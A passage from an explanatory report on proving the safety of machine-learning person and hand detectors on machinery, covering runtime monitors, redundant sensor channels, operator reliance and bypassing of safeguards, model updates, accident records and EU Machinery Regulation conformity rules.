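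Weather affects the sensors too. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, describe an outdoor test stand on German farmland that moves a child-sized dummy by day and night to test 15 sensor systems. Over 250 days, it recorded more than 6,000 measurements for each system. In fog with visibility below 200 metres, one laser scanner reported objects in its detection zone before the dummy entered it, apparently because the scanner also reacted to the fog. Meltebrink and colleagues point out that a sensor can satisfy the functional safety standards and still be unsuitable for detecting people. The harmonised standard for such sensors, IEC 61496, mostly covers indoor and industrial use, according to *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025).

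### Monitors that flag unfamiliar images

On a harvester, a simple monitor of this kind might work as follows:

1. Before the harvest, a program measures properties of the training images, such as their brightness and amount of detail, and stores the range in which nearly all of them lie.
2. During the harvest, it measures the same properties in every new camera image.
3. If a value lies outside the stored range, it flags the image as unfamiliar.
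4. The harvester stops relying on the model for that image and slows down or stops.

This monitor can catch dense fog, a dirty lens or a camera blinded by the sun, but not the kneeling person. A person who takes up 40 by 100 pixels of a full HD image fills 0.2 percent of it and hardly changes its overall brightness and detail.

There seems to be no published comparison of such monitors on machinery, but there is one from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a small object detector to find the runway in images of a landing. They trained it on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as faulty if the detector missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place or outlined it too inaccurately. Without a monitor, about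 one image in five was faulty.

They then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range specified for landing. The second compared the brightness, colour saturation and detail of each image with those of the training images. The third checked values inside the network just before its output and flagged patterns that had not occurred with correct detections during training. The table gives the results as percentages of all test images.

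| Monitor | Faulty images rejected | Faulty images accepted | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught 48 percent of the faulty images, but they rejected 40.8 percent of all images to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8 percent of the faulty ones. The share of faulty images fell only from 20.2 percent before monitoring to 17.7 percent among the accepted images. The monitor based on the network's internal workings caught the most faulty images relative to the number it rejected. It rejected about a tenth of all images and caught a fifth of the faulty ones, twice as many as random rejection would have caught.

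Comparing the check of operating conditions with chance is a little unfair, because the check is meant to reject images from outside the specified range even if the detector handles them well. Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that the monitors leave the system available too seldom for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness. With slight noise, the monitor for unfamiliar images caught every faulty image, but it rejected 99.8 percent of all images to do so. With a medium level of "frosted blur", it missed most of the errors, reducing the share of faulty images that got through only from 38.6 to 32.7 percent. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for disturbances that are rare in practice, but it would be much harder to accept on a harvester, which raises dust all day.

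In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so monitors measure substitutes such as a shift in the input data. If the model fails without such a shift, these substitutes do not reveal the failure.

### Models that report their own uncertainty

Most detectors already give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the machine can treat low scores with caution. Developers can also estimate uncertainty separately. Dario and colleagues list three methods for this but did not test them:

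- In an ensemble, developers train several models and compare their outputs. If three report a person and two do not, the result is uncertain.
- In Monte Carlo dropout, the computer runs one network several times on the same image and switches off different parts at random each time. Widely varying results indicate uncertainty.
- In conformal prediction, developers measure the model's errors on a separate set of images and use them to set a margin. A distance estimate of 12 metres might become a range of 10 to 14 metres, chosen so that 95 percent of such ranges contain the true distance.

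These methods can catch borderline cases, such as a figure half hidden by leaves that some of the models detect. They fail when the models make the same error. If no training image shows a person kneeling beside a bale, all five models in an ensemble may miss someone in that position. The 95 percent in conformal prediction is also an average over images like those used to set the margin, and it may not hold for kneeling people or for another farm.

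Object detectors also score only the objects they report, so a person they overlook doesn't get even a low score. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), which examines camera tracking of people near a mobile robot, finds that a safety margin based on uncertainty works well only if the tracking is already accurate. With poor tracking, the margin mostly adds false stops, and no margin helps with a person the camera system never detects.

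The same work shows why misses and false alarms should be considered together. In an earlier laboratory test with one participant, the detector had no misses but gave false alarms in 65 percent of the images, so the first figure alone would have made it look perfect. Both figures result largely from the stopping rule, which considered only how far to the side the person was and not how far away, and so required a stop even when the person was at a safe distance.

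### A monitor with written rules

Engineers can build a monitor without training it on examples by writing down how a working detector should behave over time and checking the detector's output against this rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) does this with a framework called FAME, tested on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Nobody appears to have published such a test on machinery, so the driving test serves as a substitute here. The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the images. A program translates the rule from mathematical notation into a small monitor, which triggers a safe response when the detector breaks the rule.

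In one test run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. If the monitor considers 20 images at a time, only 17 of them, or 85 percent, would pass, so it would raise the alarm. In another run, glare from the low sun caused the detector to stop detecting a pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor detected that somebody who had been close to the car had disappeared without leaving the area.

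Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios, the detector failed silently 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (94 percent). With so few failures, the true rate could be between about 79 and 99 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent per scenario. At that rate, a machine making 50 similar trips a day would have almost two false alarms daily. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm rate for the difficult scenarios, where glare and rain make false alarms more likely.

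The detection rate is also less informative than it looks. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor enforces, so the result shows mainly that the monitor applies its rule correctly. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule to close it. That rule would forbid the detector to report a statue where there is really a pedestrian, but the monitor cannot check during operation whether a pedestrian is really there.

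FAME can therefore catch the error when the detector reports a person intermittently or stops reporting them. It has no detections to check if the detector never reported the person, as with somebody who was already kneeling beside the bale when the harvester arrived.

### A second channel

To catch that error, the machine needs information that does not come from the first model. A second channel might use lidar, the method laser scanners use to take measurements, and its own program for finding people in the data. The harvester stops if either channel detects a person, so it misses someone only if both channels miss them.

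If each channel misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as a kneeling posture that neither channel recognises. The shared misses alone amount to

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

which is a hundred times as many. The next table adds the small chance that the remaining misses coincide.

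| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss the person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a one-percent share removes most of the calculated benefit. A manufacturer that wants to do better should look for the common causes, because making every kind of miss ten times rarer would make joint misses only about ten times rarer, not a hundred times rarer as it would with independent channels.

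The second channel also adds false alarms. If each channel stops the harvester needlessly about once every ten hours, the two together do so about once every five hours. Requiring both channels to agree before the machine stops would remove most false alarms, but either channel could then prevent a necessary stop, and the machine would miss nearly 2 people in 1,000 instead of 1.

### Programs that fail together

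Doubts about whether errors are independent predate modern machine learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using a majority vote to override a faulty version. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

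Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task among themselves. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

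Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 cases with joint failures, a figure that follows from the test statistic in the paper.

Individual pairs were further from independence. A program from California failed in all 323 cases where one program from Virginia failed, so it would have been useless as a second channel for that program. If the two had failed independently, less than one joint failure would be expected. The same Californian program failed in 325 of the 2,297 cases where another Virginia program failed. It would have reduced that program's failures sevenfold as a second channel, compared with about a thousandfold if the two had failed independently.

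The specification did not cause these errors. Several programmers, for instance, overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They limit their conclusion to this one task and do not reject the method altogether. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

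Later, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates critical systems need. At those rates, joint failures are too rare to count in tests of practical length.

### Shared errors among cameras and other sensors

Trained models can also fail together because developers often train them on the same images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared several pedestrian detectors trained on the same collection of street scenes. All of them were significantly more likely to miss people whose legs were aligned. They also had the most difficulty when something hid the lower body. A farm worker standing behind a row of crops would combine both features. The comparison shows shared weaknesses but not how often two detectors missed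 the same person, which a designer would need to know.

A second channel that uses a different type of sensor is more promising. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance and apparent size mattered more for camera detectors, while lidar detectors depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other characteristics, and detected moving people more easily. A lidar detector may therefore find a distant walker whom the camera misses. A person standing still far away is harder for both to detect, and a person lying in the grass may be too.

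Some disturbances affect only one sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. But software can freeze or delay the sensors' data before the machine combines them, and outside disturbances acting on a worn sensor can produce errors that look like ordinary clutter. On a harvester, dust that settles on the camera will probably settle on the lidar's window too.

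A conventional second channel at least does not share the model's training data. Motion detection, as used beside the fixed robot arm, would help little on a moving harvester, especially if an injured person was lying still. A thermal camera might distinguish a person from cooler soil, though less well on a summer afternoon when the soil is as warm as skin.

### Who checks the monitor

Many of these monitors are trained models too. Critics can object that a manufacturer who cannot prove the detector safe cannot prove a trained monitor safe either, and would need another monitor to check that one, and so on.

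A monitor may have an easier task than the model it checks. Checking whether a harvester is on the right field, in daylight and below a certain speed requires only a few measured values with clear limits. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based monitors. FAME's monitor is also small, using less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time, and its developers can compare its results with the written rule. They can therefore check the monitor's program without adding another monitor. This does not show that the rule covers every way the detector can endanger somebody, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME is only as good as its specifications.

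A learned monitor can also have a lower target than the detector. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the machine is allowed to miss only 1 in 10,000. The monitor then has to catch nine out of ten of the detector's misses, and catching 29 independent misses in a row would demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence. But the detector produces only one miss in every 1,000 encounters, so collecting 29 takes about 29,000 encounters, nearly as many as the roughly 30,000 needed to test the whole machine directly. The monitor reduces testing only if developers can provoke misses deliberately, for example with people in difficult postures, and if the provoked misses resemble those in the field.

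### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The evidence lacks a figure for how often two channels miss the same person in the same place. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how to collect such a figure for road traffic, by running a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes and sorting every labelled object by whether both, one or neither found it. A similar study for machinery would need an independent record of where people are, such as position transmitters worn by the test subjects, because otherwise it would not count people whom both channels missed.

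The Osnabrück researchers who built the farm test stand already have much of the equipment. Their 15 sensor systems hang on one carrier and face the same dummy in the same weather, so the existing measurements might show which systems fail together. They would still need the kneeling and lying figures that KAN asks for, and trained detectors as well as simple scanners. They should also count misses close to the machine separately, as *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) recommends for cars, because a person directly in front is in more danger than one in a distant crowd.

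If the first channel missed 300 different people and the second found all of them, the second would share at most 1 percent of the first's misses. For two channels that each miss 1 person in 1,000, the researchers could then credibly claim about 1 joint miss in 90,000. If the second channel also missed 30 of the 300, they could claim only roughly 1 in 10,000. With either result, they would have to publish the number of needless stops per hour, because a harvester could miss few people simply by stopping whenever wind moves the wheat.

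## What changes in use: reliance, bypassing, new conditions and updates

If a harvester stopped whenever wind moved the wheat, the farmer would probably find a way to switch off its detector. Tests before the sale do not measure this, because they cover the machine as it leaves the factory, with users who behave as the designers expected. Once the machine is in use, people start to rely on a safeguard or lose patience with it, employers buy different gloves, and manufacturers release new versions of the model. Any of these changes can reduce the protection even if every test result was correct.

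### Trusting the system too much or too little

In DGUV Forum, Christopher Frank of the insurers' training academy calls trust in an automated system well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much ignore its limits, overlook warnings and skip checks, while those who trust it too little lose its benefit by leaving it switched off or watching it all the time. Frank reports that a single unexpected stop is enough to lower employees' trust significantly.

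Operators learn mostly from experience, which is a poor guide to rare failures. At the made-up saw, a hand comes dangerously close once every 50 hours. If the detector misses 1 hand in 100, it fails on average once in 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of single-shift work. Until the first miss, the operator has seen the blade drop every time and has no reason to expect it to fail.

A well-known experiment suggests that people monitor an automatic system less carefully when its reliability is constant and they have other tasks. In 1993 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system checked the gauges for malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. They caught 33 percent of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it alternated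 between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught the failures efficiently in both conditions. A saw operator's situation is closer to the constant-reliability condition, since the operator has to guide a board while a steady system runs in the background. But the volunteers faced no risk of injury, and people may watch more carefully when they do.

Over-reliance can also lead to risk compensation, in which people respond to extra protection by taking more risks. Frank's figures on this come from a study of cars. Ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, was associated with a 12 percent higher accident risk, and adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front, with a 1.8 percent higher risk. Drivers with the adaptive version set it well above the speed limit. The safer distance and the higher speed may have roughly cancelled each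 other out, but the two effects cannot be separated in these figures. Drivers who like to go fast may also be more likely to buy the adaptive system.

These figures do not show whether saw operators put their hands closer to the blade once cameras are monitoring them. The cameras already track operators' hands, so a manufacturer could find out fairly easily by comparing how close the hands come to the blade in the first week and after six months.

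Risk compensation matters most where the detector misses the most hands. Injuries are roughly proportional to the number of dangerous approaches times the share of hands the detector misses. If it finds 99 of 100 hands in full view, the operator would have to come close more than 100 times as often to be worse off than without it. If it finds only half of the hands partly hidden by a board, doubling the number of such approaches cancels the benefit. The operator usually does not know in which situations the detector is weak.

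### People as the last safeguard

Many safety arguments ultimately rely on a person who can step in. Wolny and colleagues wanted manufacturers to introduce new machines with a human supervisor and reduce the supervision as evidence accumulated. Ringstad and colleagues, writing about oil and gas plants, object that methods for managing AI risks depend too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that those people can exercise meaningful control. People whom automation has excluded from the main task may be less able to intervene and may also lose the skill to do the task themselves.

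Marea de Koning studied this problem at Tampere University for off-road machines used in building, mining, forestry and farming. Automation turns the operator into a supervisor, in the cabin or at a distance, who intervenes only when something happens. In Tampere University's *Marea de Koning* (2025), the announcement of her doctoral defence, she says that people struggle to monitor complex automated systems for long periods. They become less alert, react more slowly and tire mentally, and she considers this limitation unsolved. In *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, a summary of the dissertation, de Koning (2025) still expects supervisors to remain part of the safety case for the time being, because engineers cannot yet build machines that do without them.

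Even an alert supervisor can be too slow. The driverless vehicle in the earlier example travels at 2 metres per second and has to start reacting when a person walking towards it is 7 metres away. Suppose a supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice that the vehicle is not braking and to press the stop button:

- During these 2 seconds, the vehicle and the person approach each other by (2 + 1.6) m/s × 2 s = 7.2 m.
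- During braking, they approach by another 5.2 m, as before.
- The supervisor must therefore start reacting at 12.4 m.

At that distance the detector still has 1.5 seconds before it is late, so the supervisor cannot know that it is going to fail. If the supervisor waits until the 7-metre mark, the vehicle hits the person just before the supervisor presses the button. The supervisor could stop the vehicle whenever anyone is 12 metres away, but then the detector would be pointless.

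De Koning tries to take these limits into account in the design. She defines controllability as the ability to prevent harm through the machine's timely reactions together with the supervisor's intervention, and divides it into five levels. The level depends on how well the machine detects the hazard and how far it can respond by itself, given human reaction times. She is right to include detection, because a machine that has missed somebody without detecting its error can neither react nor alert the supervisor. She also proposes a "safety reasoning module", a program that would assess the situation and determine which safety function to trigger and when.

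De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025), in *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, worked out what such a module would need on a tree harvester that feeds logs through for inspection. The requirements are stricter because the supervisor has to sit in the cabin to inspect the stems. The researchers concluded that current hardware and software limit the module and that it may not reduce risk enough on this machine. The module is still a concept, and Tampere University notes that somebody has to build it to find out whether it is useful.

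Frank gives aviation as an example of supervision that works, because airlines combine autopilots with regular training to maintain pilots' skills. But an airliner at cruising altitude usually leaves its pilots more time to react than a vehicle 7 metres away. In a factory, a supervisor can reasonably be expected to notice a dirty lens or a vehicle that has begun to pass too close to people. A safety case that relies on the supervisor to catch a single person the system misses would need evidence of how often supervisors do so late in a shift.

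### Why people disable safeguards

Bypassing means deliberately disabling a safeguard, for instance by bridging a switch or removing a cover. Accident investigations in Germany had suggested that this was common, but there were no reliable estimates and the motives were unclear, so Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied it for the accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). According to *Machine safety* (2012), an article in KAN's magazine KANBrief, they found that people had temporarily or permanently disabled about 37 percent of the protective devices, and that bypassing was also widespread on newer machines.

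This figure comes from respondents' estimates, not from a count of bridged switches. The questionnaire, which DGUV has published, asked them what percentage of devices people had bypassed. It also asked them to estimate how many machine accidents resulted from bypassing and how many companies tolerated it.

IFA carried out a second survey on machine tampering between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022. According to DGUV, it was open to all industries, whereas the first had covered metalworking firms. DGUV recruited 839 people through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media advertising. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, and that about 10,000 injuries a year result, some of them fatal. Accidents were also linked to how far management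 tolerated frequent tampering.

The two surveys do not show that bypassing has declined, because one figure refers to devices in metalworking and the other to machines in all industries. People who respond to an advertisement about bypassing may have seen more of it than their colleagues. Even if the true share were only half as large, it would matter for every argument that rests on a conventional safeguard, because a scanner protects people regardless of what the model does only if nobody has disabled the scanner.

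People bypass safeguards mostly for practical reasons. KANBrief mentions machines that offer no safe way to set them up, adjust them or clear a fault. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article written with the German accident insurers, blames most bypassing on a poor protective concept, which makes users feel harassed by the safeguard. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2024), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, developed a tool for finding incentives to bypass safeguards on a particular machine. As one remedy, they suggest a special operating mode for awkward jobs, in which the machine runs at perhaps a quarter of its speed and only while the operator holds down a control.

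A trained model can add a motive for bypassing during normal production, because it gives false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical saw runs 2,000 hours a year, so that a hand comes dangerously close 40 times, and each false alarm delays the operator by 20 seconds.

| False alarms | Per year | Share of all alarms that are false | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 2,000 | 98% | 11 hours |
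| One per 8-hour shift | 250 | 86% | 1.4 hours |
| One per 40-hour week | 50 | 56% | 17 minutes |

Eleven hours a year is not much, but the blade also drops mid-cut and may spoil the board. Most of the real alarms look needless too, because the operator would usually have pulled the hand back in time. If 1 approach in 100 would have led to an injury, the system prevents one injury in two and a half years. Over the same period, one false alarm an hour interrupts the operator 5,000 times.

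Bypassing quickly outweighs the quality of the detector. If a system is off for a share b of the dangerous approaches and misses a share m of the rest, then

share of hands without protection = b + (1 − b) × m

Suppose a detector that is always on misses 1 hand in 1,000, and its developers halve the misses by making it more sensitive. If the extra false alarms lead operators to switch it off for 1 percent of approaches, the unprotected share rises from 1 to 10.5 in 1,000, although the detector would do better in every test of misses.

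Manufacturers can learn from users bypassing a safeguard if they find out about it. IBF Solutions, a company that advises machine builders, reads the new Machinery Regulation as requiring manufacturers to analyse the causes when they learn that users regularly bypass a safeguard. Unlike a bridged switch, a camera system can record how often it is off.

### When the workplace changes

A frozen model stays the same while the workshop around it changes. The employer might replace yellow gloves with grey ones, install new lamps, or start cutting pale boards that resemble skin. Someone might move a rack so that people step out from behind it only 3 metres from a vehicle. Each of these changes can take the model outside the conditions it was tested in, and the usual fault detection doesn't catch them because nothing has broken. Ringstad and colleagues list the resulting gradual decline in performance,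 known as model drift, among the risks of AI in safety systems. They add that companies may not plan for the resources needed to maintain a model throughout its life.

Waiting for misses is a slow way to notice the decline. Suppose the grey gloves raise the share of missed hands at the saw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With one dangerous approach every 50 hours, this workshop can expect its first miss after two and a half years. A manufacturer that pools data from 500 saws would notice much sooner if all its customers bought such gloves. If only one did, that saw would add 0.4 misses a year to about 20 from the other 499, an increase too small to notice in the total.

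Even this depends on somebody recording the misses. When the model overlooks a hand and the operator pulls it back in time, the log shows an ordinary cut. The operator may not realise that the blade should have dropped. If the guard was off, they also have a reason to keep quiet. The insurers may hear about the failure only when somebody is hurt badly enough that the accident has to be reported.

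DGUV Test's principles require manufacturers to observe their products in use, and manufacturers could do this better by looking at ordinary detections. The saw's cameras film the operator's hands throughout the shift, and the hands are in no danger for nearly all of that time. If the model's average confidence score for hands drops on the day the new gloves arrive, or if it more often finds only one hand where there should be two, the change shows up within hours. These signals are indirect, because a hand may have left the picture and the scores exclude hands the model misses. They give a reason to investigate, and a test can then measure how often the model misses hands.

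The employer can also test before making the change. If several employees put on the new gloves and carry out 300 varied trials, they have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault in the example. At two trials a minute, this takes two and a half hours. They could easily miss a smaller fault, such as a rise to 1 in 500. The test will happen only if somebody knows that buying gloves can affect safety, so the manufacturer needs to list in the instructions which changes call for a new test, though it can list only those it has thought of.

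### What to test after an update

If the manufacturer retrains the model in response to new gloves, some of the old evidence may no longer hold, and which tests to repeat depends on what has changed. Svenja Granderath writes in DGUV Forum that changes to how a machine collects or evaluates data can alter the behaviour of the whole system, so assessing the model alone is not enough.

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
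|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Any detection, including those that used to work | The whole detection test, with fresh cases |
| New camera, lens or mounting | Every image the model receives | The detection test and any distance measurements |
| New computer for the same model | Rounding and response time | A comparison of outputs on stored images, and the stopping-time measurement |
| Different confidence threshold | The balance between misses and false alarms | The measurement of both rates |
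| Higher machine speed | The distance at which the model must detect people | The distance calculation, the brake tests, and detection tests at the new distance |

For a retrained model, developers should compare individual results as well as totals. If the old version missed 10 hands in a stored set of 10,000 and the new version misses 8 different ones, the total falls slightly, but the new version fails in eight cases that the old one handled. Operators who are used to the old version will not expect these failures, even if they judged that version's reliability accurately.

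Stored images are useful for finding such cases but not for demonstrating a miss rate, because developers gradually adapt their models to a test set they reuse. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 fresh trials, so monthly updates would require 36,000 a year. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to update rarely, but postponing an update leaves a known fault in use. Until the new version has passed its tests, they can restrict the operating conditions, for example by forbidding the grey gloves. Some updates may also legally count as a substantial modification, which can require a new assessment of the machine.

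### What accident records show

Documented deaths involving robots provide less evidence about trained models than the headlines suggest. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea seized and crushed a technician who had come to check it. Early press reports claimed that it had mistaken him for a box, but police told the Associated Press that it was a simple machine without AI. Its sensors identified boxes, and security footage showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it. Police were still investigating technical defects and human error at the time.

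If the police were right, the robot correctly recognised a box but could not recognise the man holding it. Steimers and Schneider suggest letting a gripper close only on listed workpieces, but that would not have saved him. He would have needed a safeguard that detected people or kept the arm still while anyone was within reach.

Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, in *Smart but Safe*, describe an earlier death at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, in 2015. A technician from an outside company was setting up a robot inside its protective fence when it caught him and pressed him against a metal plate. They attribute this to a configuration error in a robot programmed for one specific process, so the cause was not a failure of perception. In both cases the victim was an outside technician working close to the robot to set it up or check it. A model tested only in normal production might not protect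 people reliably during this kind of work. Two cases cannot show how common such accidents are, but they fit the surveys, in which set-up and troubleshooting are typical occasions for bypassing safeguards.

Official statistics are much larger but too coarse to identify a model's errors. De Koning cites 3,286 fatal and 2.97 million non-fatal accidents at work in the European Union in 2022, often attributed to a loss of control of machinery. That category could include both a system's failure to detect a person and a worn valve. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents covers all kinds of AI and draws on news reports, so it is far more likely to include a death than a cut finger, and it will hardly ever include a near miss.

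Neither kind of record can show by itself whether a safeguard works. Suppose 1,000 ordinary saws have ten reportable accidents a year, and 1,000 saws with a camera system have two. An accident database would contain the two but not the eight that the cameras prevented. If it also leaves out how many saws have cameras and how many hours they run, a reader cannot tell whether two is good or bad. One well-documented case in an incident database can still reveal a kind of failure that nobody had considered. The investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, whether the system was switched on, and what the cameras recorded in the seconds before the accident.

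## What law and safety standards accept as proof

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require new machines to log the versions of safety software uploaded to them and keep each entry for five years. This should make it easier for an accident investigator to establish which version of a model was running. The log exists only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies with the law, so an investigator may need their help to see it.

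The Machinery Regulation also settles what manufacturers have to prove before they sell a machine in the European Union, and who checks the proof.

### Requirements without numbers

The essential health and safety requirements are short and mostly absolute. Designers must reduce risks in the same order as in ISO 12100. Neither a hardware fault nor an error in the logic of a control system may lead to a hazardous situation. A protective device such as a light curtain must ensure that nobody can reach parts while they are moving.

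None of these requirements includes a permitted failure rate. Taken literally, they would rule out even a light curtain at PL e, which may fail dangerously once in 10 million hours. Harmonised standards set the permitted rates, and the European Union presumes that a machine built to one of these standards meets the requirements it covers. In practice, therefore, a rule that a fault must never cause danger becomes a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

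Nobody has yet set numerical criteria for trained models. EUROGIP wrote in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the new law's requirements apply in full, although harmonised standards on AI were not yet available. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 existing standards for reuse. The Commission will add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer of a hand detector therefore has to argue directly from the legal text that its product complies.

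Manufacturers might rely on a clause that covers requirements the state of the art does not allow them to meet in full. The machine must then come as close as possible to meeting them. But this would be a poor defence wherever a fence or a light curtain could meet the requirement, because the state of the art then allows compliance.

KAN said in 2025 that a wrong decision by the AI must demonstrably not make the whole machine behave unsafely. This demand closely resembles the rule on errors in control logic, but adds the word "demonstrably", so the manufacturer has to prove it. That is fairly easy for a driverless vehicle with a laser scanner. If a detector is the only protection, however, a miss is itself the unsafe behaviour, so the manufacturer would need a second channel or some other way to control the error. KAN is slightly less strict about driverless farm machines, asking only that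 they detect people "sufficiently reliably".

### The guard on the saw

Where an operator has to work close to a moving part, as at a table saw, European Union law requires fixed or interlocked guards over the sections that do no cutting, and adjustable guards that restrict access to the rest. A camera system cannot replace these guards, even if it rarely misses a hand. IFA's condition that the guard stay on the Altendorf saw therefore matches a legal duty.

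According to the European Commission, the draft revision of ISO 12100, the main standard on machine safety, would allow other solutions where fixed and interlocked guards are not practical. France told the expert group in April 2026 that this appears incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. If so, a designer could follow the revised standard and still break the law. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only way to comply, while others stressed the law's safety aims. They broadly agreed that the draft needs improvement and alignment.

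### Who checks the proof

For most machines, nobody outside the company checks the proof before the sale. The manufacturer assesses the machine, writes the documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Authorities can ask for the documents afterwards, including the source code or programming logic if necessary. This power is of limited use for neural networks, because the European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, and a network's parameters are not written in one.

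Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body, which can examine a sample of the product, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each unit. Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning systems that ensure a safety function. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

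Part B has 19 categories, including table saws, protective devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers of these products may declare conformity themselves only if they build the product to harmonised standards that are specific to its category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body.

Certificates issued for saws or sensors under the old directive remain valid until they expire. If the new AI requirements apply to a certified product, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat the rest of the examination.

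### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Wolny and colleagues interpret the term as covering only systems that keep learning after they are sold. Under that interpretation, a model frozen before sale would fall outside Part A.

Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, reads it much more broadly. It argues that the law classifies systems by what they can do rather than when they learned to do it. In its view, a frozen network is unpredictable because it relies on its training to respond to situations it has never met. Most machine learning in a safety function would therefore belong in Part A.

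The consequences depend on how the product reaches the market. Take a frozen model that detects people and stops a machine.

| The frozen detector | If frozen models are not self-evolving | If they are |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately, with no harmonised standard that covers it | Notified body | Notified body |
| Sold separately, and built fully to a harmonised standard that covers it | Manufacturer's own declaration | Notified body |
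| Built by a vehicle maker into its own driverless vehicle | Manufacturer's own declaration | Notified body |

At present, the first row applies to detectors sold separately, so the dispute makes no difference to them until a suitable standard appears.

The third row matters sooner. The European Union treats a component as a safety component only if someone sells it separately, and Annex I does not list driverless vehicles. Under the narrow reading, a vehicle maker that trains its own detector therefore seems to need no outside check, even if the detector is the only thing that stops the vehicle. It would need one if it sold the detector to someone else. Under the broad reading, the built-in detector falls into Part A. The notified bodies have agreed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) to assess only the built-in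 system in that case, not the whole vehicle.

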